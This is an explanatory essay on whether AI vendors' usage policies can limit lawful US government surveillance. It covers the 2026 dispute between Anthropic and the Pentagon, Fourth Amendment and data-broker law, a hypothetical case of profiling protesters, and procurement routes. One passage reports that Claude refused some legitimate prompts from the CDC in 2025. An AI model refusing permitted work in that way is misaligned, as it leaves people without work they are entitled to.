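# Can AI vendors' usage policies limit government surveillance that the law permits?

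## The question and the dispute that raised it

Some AI vendors have usage policies that forbid customers to use their models for mass surveillance of a country's own people. US law is in some places more permissive. For example, a federal agency can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and it may then want to use a model to search the records and draw conclusions from them. The question is whether a vendor can forbid that use if no statute or court does.

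The question became pressing in February 2026, when Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for everything the law allows. The department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, responded by excluding Anthropic from its work. OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, signed a deal with the department.

### Usage policies, laws and technical controls

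A usage policy is a private document that binds a customer only if the customer has accepted it in a contract. A contract term that forbids a use the law would allow is called a use restriction. An agency that violates one breaches its contract with the vendor, but that alone does not violate a surveillance statute.

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the litigation over the dispute, distinguishes technical controls, which work without anyone's promise, from contractual limits. The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: training that shapes how the model behaves, safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, and the usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has less protection. Its monitor records a risk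 score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The court called the usage policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit".

A technical control can block a customer's legitimate work, whereas a contract term leaves the customer free to submit a prompt and argue about it afterwards. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, which was using the commercial model. Nothing in the court record suggests that Anthropic meant to obstruct the agency, and the company worked with its partners and the government to open the model to the agency's work.

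Makers of cameras or databases could also restrict how their products are used, but restrictions on a general-purpose model are harder to write and matter more. Buying a network of street cameras reveals much of what the buyer intends, and a seller who dislikes the purpose can decline the sale. The Pentagon bought Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning, simulation and cyber operations, but the same model can also build profiles from purchased location records, without another purchase that the vendor could notice or refuse. The vendor therefore has to sell the whole capability and then try to exclude one use.

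The model also removes a practical limit. Agencies could already buy location data, browsing histories and financial records, as the Internet Governance Project points out, but there was too much material, too widely scattered, for anyone to analyse comprehensively. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, likewise argues in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that a powerful model can assemble individually harmless pieces of data into a full picture of any person's life, automatically and for a great many people. This is a difference of degree, since ordinary software has matched records across databases for decades. But an analyst used to have to read the material that software couldn't match and write up what it suggested about each person, and there were too few analysts to do this on a large scale, whether or not the law limited it.

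### From first deployment to the lawsuits

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Late that year, according to Scientific American, Anthropic made it available on a platform run by Palantir, a data analytics company, with security clearance up to the "secret" level. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI received awards of the same size.

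The terms for Pentagon work were already looser than those for the public. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, took charge of its AI portfolio in August 2025 and began to question Anthropic's terms. That autumn, while the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, the Pentagon told the company to drop every use restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. By Michael's account, which The Republic reported, he raised a series of scenarios, including a hypersonic missile and a drone swarm, and Anthropic offered an exception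 for each. He concluded that exceptions could not work because nobody could predict twenty years of uses.

The disagreement sharpened after US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in early January 2026, reportedly with help from Claude. A senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had afterwards asked Palantir about the model's role in a way that implied disapproval (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*). Anthropic denied this. Amodei confirmed to the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use, but the inquiry alarmed Michael. He told a podcast that he had wondered what would happen if "some refusal happened for the next fight" (Fortune, 2026).

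On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand on Anthropic a general rule. In the Department of War (2026) memorandum on AI strategy, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier on security grounds, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February and remarked that the Pentagon was threatening to treat the company as a danger to national security and its product as essential to it.

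On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. The same day, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work. Its agreement combines an "all lawful purposes" clause with some limits on surveillance, as the company explained in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning, Michael was still sending Amodei draft contract language, commenting that the two sides were "very close".

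Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The district court in California ruled largely for Anthropic in August, but in September a divided federal appeals court in Washington upheld a designation under a separate statute. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, Morse (2026) reports in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*.

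### What each side argued

Anthropic gave two reasons for its surveillance restriction, and either could be right even if the other were wrong. One was that the law has not caught up with the technology. Amodei wrote that where AI-driven mass surveillance is legal, this is the only reason, and he gave the purchase of Americans' movement and browsing records as the example. In its emails to Michael, the company similarly said that AI enables surveillance that "existing law was not written to address".

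Anthropic's other reason was that, based on Claude's training and testing, it did not consider the model safe for this work. It thought Claude might gather more information about US persons (broadly, citizens and lawful permanent residents) than the user intended. Any manufacturer may warn that its product is unfit for a purpose. But this seems to me the lesser part of the case on surveillance, because a better model would resolve the safety concern while making the worry about the law worse. Amodei relied on reliability mainly when discussing weapons, and allowed that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, which is a judgment about what a government ought to do.

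Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence work, accepted that the Pentagon could choose another contractor rather than keep buying on these terms, and offered to help it switch. In a later statement, *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that operational decisions belong to the military and that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, first responded that it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal (ClickOrlando, 2026). Michael made a more fundamental objection in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). He said that Congress writes bills, the president signs them and agencies write regulations, and that a company adding rules "above and beyond what Congress has passed" is taking over a decision that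 belongs to them. He told CBS News in *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud* that the Pentagon would be responsible if the military used the technology unlawfully.

This argument has some merit. A vendor whose model is deeply embedded in classified systems has leverage that voters did not give it, and a commander cannot sensibly stop to consult a vendor in the middle of an operation. Michael later testified in a written declaration that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call in real time for an exception to one of the two restrictions. The court found no evidence that the company had sought any other part in operational decisions.

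The democratic argument is weaker as an objection to declining a sale. A company that refuses to supply a tool for some purpose does not make that purpose illegal, and the government can still buy elsewhere. The harder the company is to replace, the closer its refusal comes to a veto. Some of the rules Michael invoked also came from the Pentagon rather than Congress, and as Security Management's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails* notes, the department could change those policies by itself.

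If mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal, a clause forbidding it should not restrict the Pentagon any further. Yet Michael, who offered to acknowledge the existing surveillance laws in writing, would not include the prohibition itself. Anthropic complained that the proposed wording would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will. A commentary in Tech Policy Press infers that the government considers domestic mass surveillance sometimes legal. The refusal does not quite establish this, since a buyer might object on principle to giving any supplier grounds to dispute its conduct.

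Michael's account of the talks is better evidence. He said on the podcast that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people". Much of that activity can be lawful, and it is close to what Amodei meant by mass surveillance. Parnell apparently used the phrase for what the law forbids, while Amodei used it for bulk analysis, whether or not the law forbids it. Bulk analysis means searching, joining or profiling records about very many people, most of them suspected of nothing. None of this establishes that the Pentagon was using Claude for bulk analysis, and Anthropic said its restrictions were not a response to any existing use.

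### What a restriction needs in order to work

For a use restriction to prevent surveillance that the law permits, five conditions have to hold.

1. The agency agrees to the restriction. The Pentagon worked under Anthropic's terms through 2025 and then decided that it would no longer accept them, though it did agree to some surveillance wording with OpenAI.

2. The restriction covers the conduct. The official who spoke to Axios complained of a considerable gray area around what counts as mass surveillance. A vendor has the opposite worry, that a clause which merely repeats existing law leaves every lawful use open.

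3. Someone in a position to object notices a breach. An agency that means to keep its word may need no watching, but one that reads the clause narrowly will not report itself. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude.

4. Someone can stop the breach. Once Claude is running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. OpenAI kept more control on paper, by supplying its models only through the cloud and running its own filters and monitoring around them.

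5. The agency cannot easily go elsewhere. In February the same official conceded that Claude would be difficult to replace quickly, because the other companies' models were "just behind" in specialised government applications. Soon after the break, in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO 'pretty confident' about life after Anthropic*, Michael expected to replace it within six months and said that the Pentagon had already deployed OpenAI's models. If a competitor will do the work that Anthropic refuses, the restriction keeps Claude out of the surveillance but does not prevent it.

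## What US law lets agencies do with purchased and third-party data

The Pentagon's spokesman said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal, which is true of some methods. An agency that recorded everyone's phone calls without court orders would violate several statutes and the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. But the law is looser about records that people have already given to a company, and looser still when those records are for sale. A vendor's restrictions would add the most to existing law in these cases.

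### From bank records to phone locations

The Fourth Amendment limits the government only when it conducts a search or a seizure. Since the 1960s, courts have treated a government intrusion as a search if it violates an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally have no such expectation in information they have given to a company or another person.

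The third-party doctrine comes from two cases. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents obtained a suspect's cancelled cheques and deposit slips from his banks. The Supreme Court held that this did not intrude on his Fourth Amendment rights, because he had voluntarily given the information to the banks and taken the risk that they would pass it on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the police had a telephone company record the numbers a robbery suspect dialled from home, without a warrant. The Court held that they did not need one, because he had conveyed the numbers to the company by dialling them.

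Congress later restored some protection by statute. It limited federal access to bank records in 1978, and in 1986 it required a court order for recording dialled numbers. It has never passed a similar statute covering data brokers' sales to federal agencies.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made the first large exception to the doctrine. Police investigating a string of shop robberies had obtained a suspect's location records from his wireless carriers, using court orders that required less evidence than a warrant. The records logged his phone's location about a hundred times a day, but only to within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. It reasoned that a log of someone's movements reveals far more than deposit slips or dialled numbers, and that people do not really choose to share their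 location with a carrier because nobody can easily live without a phone.

The ruling was narrow and left *Miller* and *Smith* in place. The Court did not decide whether police need a warrant for less than seven days of records or for a list of every phone near a given place, and it did not consider collection for national security.

The Supreme Court returned to the first two of these points in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). A man had robbed a credit union in Virginia, and the police had no suspect. They got a warrant ordering Google to search its Location History database for every phone within 150 metres of the building during the hour around the robbery. The database logged users' positions about every two minutes, to within 20 metres. Google produced anonymous records for 19 users. The police picked nine, received two hours of movements for each, and then asked for three names, including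 Okello Chatrie's.

The government argued that two hours of records was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to turn the feature on. Six of the nine justices disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of them, held that the length of the period does not matter, because officials who can pick any few hours out of a record of everyone's movements already have "a virtual panopticon". She also held that people do not give up their privacy by doing ordinary things on a phone, even things they must opt in to. The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was good enough back to the appeals court, which may still let prosecutors use the evidence if the police relied on the warrant in good faith.

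Police now normally need a warrant to demand phone-location records from a company, however short the period. Legal protection for other records is less certain. Justice Samuel Alito noted in dissent that card payment records can show which political and religious groups people give to and which clinics they visit, yet under *Miller* the Fourth Amendment still does not protect those records. He also asked about Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments, but the Supreme Court majority did not answer. Some courts still apply the third-party doctrine to digital records. Fallon, a business litigator, cites *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches.

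The method used in *Chatrie* is already obsolete. In July 2025 Google moved Location History onto users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants. But brokers still have location data to sell.

### Buying instead of demanding

In *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the government compelled companies to hand over records. Most of the relevant law is about compulsion, which an agency doesn't use when it buys records.

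The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires agencies to get a warrant, court order or subpoena before they can make phone and internet companies disclose customers' data, and it mostly forbids those companies from volunteering the data to the government. But the Act covers providers of communication and remote computing services, not data brokers. A provider may generally sell a private buyer any records other than the contents of messages, and the Act does not stop that buyer from reselling them to an agency.

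*Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court brief supporting Anthropic from two advocacy groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, describes how the US military bought location data collected through phone apps. A company called X-Mode paid developers to put its code in their apps, including a weather app and popular Muslim prayer and dating apps. The code sent users' locations to X-Mode, which sold them to US military customers. US Special Operations Command bought a product called Locate X, which lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the tracked phones inside it and follow any of them elsewhere. Police needed a warrant to make Google run roughly the same kind of search.

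The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), part of the Pentagon, acknowledged in 2021 that it had been buying location data collected from US phones for two and a half years. The DIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and three other Pentagon components have also bought access to internet traffic records that can reveal which sites a person visits. Civilian agencies that buy personal data include the FBI, the Internal Revenue Service, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Department of Homeland Security. These examples come from an advocacy brief, but they rest largely on the agencies' own letters and memoranda and on press reports.

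In a 2022 report, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, described several arguments for buying data without a warrant. Some purchases may differ enough from the compelled disclosure in *Carpenter* to fall outside that ruling. Intelligence work may be a "special need" to which the usual warrant rule does not apply. A third argument is that the seller can consent to the sale, at least when the person the data is about isn't present and objecting.

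*Chatrie* has weakened the consent argument. If location records remain private to the phone's user while Google holds them, it is hard to see why a broker's willingness to sell them should end the user's interest in them. Similarly, a landlord generally cannot consent to a police search of a tenant's flat. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) likewise argue in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* that payment should make little difference. They acknowledge that the Court did not address these purchases, and Laperruque works for CDT, which campaigns against them. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers suggests only that the ruling could help limit access through brokers.

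The government still has ways to distinguish the case. Kagan stressed that Google's users consult and edit their Location History like a private journal, whereas few people have seen a broker's file on them. That distinction is weak, because *Carpenter* protected carriers' records, which people never see either. A better distinction is that an app's terms may permit the company to sell its users' locations, while Google had promised to guard Chatrie's records against unauthorised disclosure. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but would have relied on property law, gave weight to that promise. His approach might therefore protect a Google user but not someone who accepted a weather app's terms allowing such sales.

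Until a court rules against them, agencies can treat the purchases as lawful. Even Samir Jain, CDT's vice president of policy, said that the law does not prohibit an agency from buying data in bulk and having AI analyse it (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*). He said this in March, before *Chatrie*, but the statutes on this point have not changed since.

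### Rules that the executive can rewrite

Most rules written specifically for purchased data come from the agencies that buy it. ODNI observed in a 2022 report that the government could never have ordered billions of people to carry tracking devices and keep records of their reading, yet smartphones and web tracking have had that effect. In 2024 ODNI issued a policy framework on commercially available information, meaning personal data that anyone, including an agency, can buy. It tells intelligence agencies to gather as little sensitive data about people as they feasibly can, but only as far as their mission and administrative needs allow. An agency that considers the data necessary for its mission can therefore keep buying it.

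The Pentagon's 2016 manual on intelligence activities treats anything the public can buy or subscribe to as "publicly available". Pentagon intelligence staff may deliberately collect such information about US persons if they reasonably believe that one of their functions requires it. The ACLU and CDT doubt that even this modest test applies to worldwide datasets, because the Pentagon can say it sought foreigners' records and did not intend to collect the Americans' records mixed in with them.

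Internal rules can still have some effect. The DIA keeps US location points in a separate database and requires approval from its own officials for each search. In 2021 it said it had approved five searches in two and a half years. If that is right, the agency rarely searched the database, even though no court supervised the searches.

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, covers intelligence collection more broadly. The NSA relies on it to gather communications abroad without warrants, in programmes that no statute governs. Americans' messages and location records are collected too, because they often pass through foreign networks. In 2013, journalists using documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, reported that the agency was collecting nearly five billion phone-location records a day. A vendor worried about bulk analysis therefore has to consider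 data that agencies collect themselves, as well as data they buy from brokers.

The president can amend or revoke an executive order alone. The defence secretary can change the manual with the attorney general's approval, and the director of national intelligence can withdraw the framework. None of them needs approval from Congress or a court. This is a problem for a contract that relies on these policies. Jain told Nolan that nothing in the terms OpenAI had released would prevent the Pentagon from changing the policies later.

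The executive cannot rewrite the Stored Communications Act or the Constitution, but it interprets them before courts do, often in secret. For nearly a decade, the government collected records of almost every domestic phone call under a statute that covered records "relevant" to an investigation. Its secret theory was that all the records were relevant because a few might prove useful later.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) authorised the government to target foreigners abroad without individual warrants and collect their communications, including those with Americans. According to the ACLU and CDT, it had nearly 300,000 targets and brought in hundreds of millions of communications a year, which analysts could search for Americans' messages. The law lapsed at midnight on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to renew it, according to Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance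 for Sale*. Collection continues because existing court orders allow it until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. The lapse does not affect agencies' data purchases, which did not depend on Section 702. Anthropic reportedly had no objection to the use of Claude on material collected under FISA.

The Privacy Act of 1974 mainly governs how federal agencies keep and share records about citizens and permanent residents, and it does not forbid agencies to buy such records. It covers only records that an agency retrieves by a name or other personal identifier, so a large file of anonymous location points may fall outside it until someone looks up a person. Agencies can share records for any "routine use" that they have announced and that fits the purpose for which they collected the records. They can also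 exempt many intelligence and law enforcement files from some of the Act's duties.

A stronger provision bars agencies from keeping a record of how someone exercises First Amendment rights, which include speech and assembly, unless a statute or that person authorises the record, or it is pertinent to an authorised law enforcement activity. Agencies cannot exempt themselves from this rule.

### Profiling everyone at a protest

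Suppose 10,000 people attend a protest in a city park, and a federal agency wants to know who they are but does not suspect them of any crime. The agency ordinarily could not get a warrant, because that requires probable cause to believe a search would find evidence of a crime.

The agency starts by buying a month of phone-location records for the whole city. No statute clearly forbids this. The Stored Communications Act does not cover the broker, and the Pentagon maintains that FISA does not cover such purchases either. *Chatrie* left the constitutional question unsettled. Police investigating a crime would need a warrant to make a phone company produce the same records, but it is disputed whether any agency needs one to buy them.

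Next it searches the records for phones that were in the park that afternoon. If the police had forced a company to run this search, *Chatrie* would clearly apply. Kagan used a political rally as an example of an event that such a search lets officers single out. With purchased data, the government can argue that looking through its own files is not a search, and that any objection should have been to the purchase. The Supreme Court has not resolved this.

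The 2016 manual also bars Pentagon intelligence agencies from collecting information about US persons solely to monitor activity that the First Amendment protects. The word "solely" limits the rule considerably, because an official who was also looking for foreign influence or threats to a nearby base could claim another purpose.

The location records contain advertising identifiers, which apps use to recognise a phone, but no names. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has claimed that the absence of names removes any Fourth Amendment problem. Laperruque and Ringrose call the claim spurious because a buyer can work out who the owners are, and they are surely right about the facts. A phone that is regularly at one house at night and one office on weekdays will usually belong to one identifiable person. The agency can find that person's name in property records, voter files or a profile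 bought from another broker.

An agency may lawfully consult any one of these public records, but it is less clear that it may combine as many as it likes. *Carpenter* rested partly on people's expectation of privacy in the whole of their movements, including the many they make in public. That reasoning could extend to a file assembled from many harmless sources, though the Supreme Court has not extended it that far.

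The agency might also add records that the government already holds. Nazzaro reports in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* that ICE has been receiving taxpayer data from the Internal Revenue Service, Medicaid data from the health department and passenger data from the Transportation Security Administration. Some of these records have their own confidentiality statutes, so whether the law lets the agency add them would depend on the source. Once the agency files the combined results under people's names, the Privacy Act applies too.

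Finally, the agency gives a model each person's movements, purchases and public posts, and asks for a profile covering the person's job, religion, politics and friends. The law regulates this step least specifically. No general federal statute forbids an agency from running a model over data it lawfully holds, and a court may well find that the analysis is not a new search.

The Privacy Act's restriction on records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights is the most direct obstacle, because a list of protesters is such a record. The dispute would be over whether the exception for law enforcement applies. Federal appeals courts disagree about how long that exception lasts. The D.C. Circuit has allowed the FBI to keep a record that was pertinent to law enforcement when the bureau collected it. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held in 2019 that the record must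 be pertinent to a current law enforcement activity. Under either reading, an agency would have no good justification for profiling 10,000 people whom it never suspected of anything. But it could call the profiling an assessment of threats to public safety and defend it on that basis.

The First Amendment also applies directly, though its limits on quiet observation are uncertain. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped a state from forcing a civil rights organisation to reveal its members, because disclosure would deter people from joining. That case again involved compulsion, whereas an agency with purchased data does not need to ask the organisers for a list. *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) was closer to the example, since the Army had been gathering information on civilian political activity. The Court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs alleged only that the programme's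 existence deterred them, so it never decided whether the surveillance was constitutional.

Settled law bars officials from punishing people for peaceful protest. An agency that used the profiles to arrest protesters or deny them benefits in retaliation would be in much more legal trouble than one that only kept the profiles.

Agencies already do parts of this. The ACLU and CDT describe a Customs and Border Protection program that analyses drivers' travel patterns and flags "suspicious" vehicles for agents to stop, and State Department tools that review social media for alleged terrorist sympathies, but neither covers the full sequence. The Pentagon may be unlikely to carry it out. Emil Michael, its under secretary, said that it was "not the FBI" or the Department of Homeland Security, and called the suggestion that it wanted to spy on Americans "crazy". Owen Daniels of Georgetown University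 told Nazzaro that it seemed unlikely that the Pentagon was looking to use Anthropic for mass surveillance, given the restrictions in US law. Those restrictions are firmer at some steps of the example than at others.

### What a model changes in cost and scale

Most of the saving comes from having a model do the reading and writing that analysts used to do about each person. Suppose an analyst works 2,000 hours a year at $100 an hour and needs four hours for each profile, so a profile costs $400. Suppose a model reads 50,000 tokens (word fragments, perhaps 37,000 words) about each person and writes 2,000, at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. The model then costs 18 cents a profile.

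| Who writes the profiles | 10,000 people | 1 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | $4 million and 20 working years | $400 million and 2,000 working years |
| A model | $1,800 | $180,000 |
| A model, with an analyst checking each profile for five minutes | $85,000 | $8.5 million |

These figures are illustrative and leave out the price of the data and the work of setting up the system, but the conclusion does not depend on exact figures. If the model cost ten times as much, it would still be more than 200 times cheaper than the analysts. It would also be faster. If each profile took two minutes and the agency ran 100 copies at once, it would finish the profiles for the protest in under three and a half hours.

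The human check accounts for most of the cost in the last row, so an agency short of money has a reason to skip it, which would leave the mistakes in the files. Police in the United States have wrongly arrested at least 12 people after face recognition software misidentified them, even though officers in those cases had only one match to verify at a time.

Officials can adopt a convenient method quickly. Google received its first geofence warrant, the kind used in *Chatrie*, in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, even though each one required an application to a judge. Agencies can profile people with purchased data without such an application.

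Faster, cheaper profiling may eventually affect the law too. In *Carpenter*, the Court reasoned that people could once expect not to be followed for weeks because doing so was difficult, expensive and therefore rare. It imposed a legal limit after technology made such tracking easy. A challenger could make the same argument about profiles that used to take half a day each. That would extend the Court's reasoning, however, because *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* concerned how the government obtained records, not what it did with them afterwards.

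### Bills in Congress

Amodei has said that it is Congress's job to deal with this. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have required agencies to get a warrant before buying certain personal data from brokers. The House passed it in 2024, but the Senate took no action, and the bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025. In July 2026, Laperruque and Ringrose were still recommending similar legislation as a faster remedy than years of litigation.

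During this year's dispute over Section 702, a bipartisan group tried again to impose warrant requirements on data purchases, through the Government Surveillance Reform Act. Congress enacted none of the reforms before Section 702 lapsed, according to Criminal Legal News. It had still not renewed the section by late November.

The renewal of Section 702 may now become part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, has described a plan to attach the renewal to the bill before the current Congress ends (Baratta 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Jim Himes, the senior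 Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants Congress to renew Section 702 before the end of the session, though Democratic supporters of the law had not committed to using the defence bill. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Himes expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702".

For the same reason, some opponents would rather wait. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who has long sought a warrant requirement, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. Any bill not passed before the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

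Renewing Section 702 unchanged would not restrict agencies' purchases of data. Neither would a warrant requirement that applied only to searches of communications collected under that section, so a reform reported as a FISA warrant requirement could still leave brokers free to sell data to agencies. A warrant requirement for purchases would stop the agency in the protest example from buying location records without a warrant, but it would not, by itself, stop the agency from running a model over public posts, public records and files the government already has.

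## How a use restriction gets into a government contract, and how it is kept out

A vendor may lawfully restrict what a government customer does with its model. Agencies have no general right to use a product for everything the law allows, and they routinely accept limits on the software they buy, such as caps on the number of users or bans on reverse engineering. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, made this point early in the dispute, in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* Whether a restriction binds an agency depends on how the agency bought the model, the type of contract and what the two sides negotiated.

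Anthropic's two restrictions had an unusual subject, because most licence limits protect the seller's revenue or intellectual property. But no procurement rule invalidates a limit on the ground that the vendor's reason for it is moral rather than commercial.

A usage policy binds an agency only if it is part of a contract. An employee usually cannot make it part of one by clicking "I agree", because only officials with contracting authority can commit the agency. Whether the policy enters the contract by default depends largely on how the agency buys the product.

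### Six routes of purchase

Most federal purchases of AI are commercial purchases under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal buying. Under a long-standing rule, an agency buying software takes the licence the seller customarily gives the public, as long as that licence is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs. The vendor's terms are therefore the default, and a usage policy that forms part of them binds the agency. The agency can ask for wider rights, but the vendor has to agree and will often want something in return. The condition about the government's needs lets an agency reject the licence or bargain over it, but not ignore terms it has already agreed to.

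The Pentagon's supplement to the FAR has a similar rule, so it matters whether a model counts as commercial software. Under a standard Pentagon clause, *Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025), software can qualify if it was developed or regularly used for non-governmental purposes and the seller has offered it to the public. The ordinary version of Claude clearly qualifies. Claude Gov is a less clear case, because a version made for government customers qualifies only if the changes to the public product are minor.

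Many agencies get AI tools, such as Microsoft Copilot or Google Gemini, as add-ons to software they already license. The existing agreement then covers the AI. To change the terms for the AI alone, an agency would have to reopen the whole enterprise agreement, so the software company's standard terms usually prevail. If the software company uses another developer's model, that developer's usage policy applies to the agency only if the software company has written it into its own terms.

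The third route is the schedule run by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency for civilian needs. GSA negotiates a master agreement with each supplier, and other agencies place orders under it. These agreements typically include the vendor's standard licence, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. If the licence contains a usage policy, an agency ordering under the agreement generally cannot override it. GSA can change the master terms, and its decisions affect agencies across the government. In October 2026, eight months after the president told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, GSA expanded a government-wide deal offering agencies 40 per cent off Claude, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026).

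Part 15 of the FAR, which covers negotiated purchases, gives agencies more room to write their own terms than any other part. Negotiators don't have to start from either side's standard licence. A usage policy binds the agency if they put it in the contract, and an agency with enough patience can insist on leaving it out. But these purchases are slow and involve a lot of procedure, so agencies tend to avoid them for AI, and Pentagon leaders have told their staff to prefer faster commercial routes.

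The FAR does not govern other transaction agreements, which agencies use mainly for research and prototypes. The Pentagon used them for its July 2025 awards to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The parties negotiate the terms, which can include the vendor's restrictions on use or broad rights of use for the government. If the agreement doesn't address an issue, neither side can rely on a regulatory default.

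Finally, an agency can get a model through a prime contractor, the company that contracts directly with the agency and builds someone else's model into its product. Claude ran on classified networks this way, inside Palantir's Maven Smart System. Anthropic can hold Palantir to the usage policy that Palantir accepted, but the Pentagon is bound only by its own contract with Palantir. If a prime contractor promised the model's developer that its customers would respect the policy, but promised the agency unrestricted use, the agency could ignore the policy without breaking any promise, and the developer would have to complain to the prime contractor.

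Published accounts often leave out which route a vendor used. OpenAI described its Pentagon deal as an "agreement", a "contract" and a "deal" without naming the type. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) argues that without knowing the type, nobody can tell whether a vendor's "red lines" are enforceable.

### What federal law strikes from a vendor's licence

In practice, the government and the vendor edit the vendor's standard commercial licence to remove terms that violate federal law, according to Thompson Hine's *Government Increases Compliance Obligations for Contractors Providing or Using AI* (2026). The usual example is indemnification, a promise to cover the vendor's losses if someone sues it. The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not appropriated, and an unlimited promise to pay future losses does that. The FAR makes such a promise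 unenforceable against the government even if an employee has clicked to accept it.

Automatic renewal raises a similar problem because it can commit next year's money before Congress has provided it. Terms that choose a state's law are also a problem because federal law governs federal contracts, and so are terms that send disputes to private arbitration, because agencies need authority to arbitrate.

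A limit on use, by contrast, commits no public money and does not take disputes away from the courts or tribunals that Congress chose. It only defines what the vendor has agreed to sell. It might still conflict with a statute in an unusual case, for instance if a licence barred an agency from giving auditors records that the law requires it to hand over. But a law that permits an agency to analyse purchased location data does not require any company to supply a model for that purpose, and an agency that finds the limit unacceptable can decline the licence.

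Vendors often revise their usage policies online without asking customers. GSA's standard terms have long allowed a supplier to make minor changes to its licence on its own, but required the government's agreement to material ones, such as a change that significantly reduces the government's rights. A ban on surveillance is therefore more likely to bind an agency if it was in the policy when the agency signed than if the vendor added it later.

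The government is rewriting the FAR, following an April 2025 executive order that called for removing excessive purchasing rules. In June 2026 the FAR Council (2026), which consists of the White House procurement office, the Pentagon, GSA and NASA, began to propose twelve rules that would together streamline the entire regulation. Agencies already apply the rewritten text through class deviations, which are standing permissions to depart from the published regulation. The Department of Commerce (2025) set 15 January 2026 as the date for its version, which covers every revised part of the FAR.

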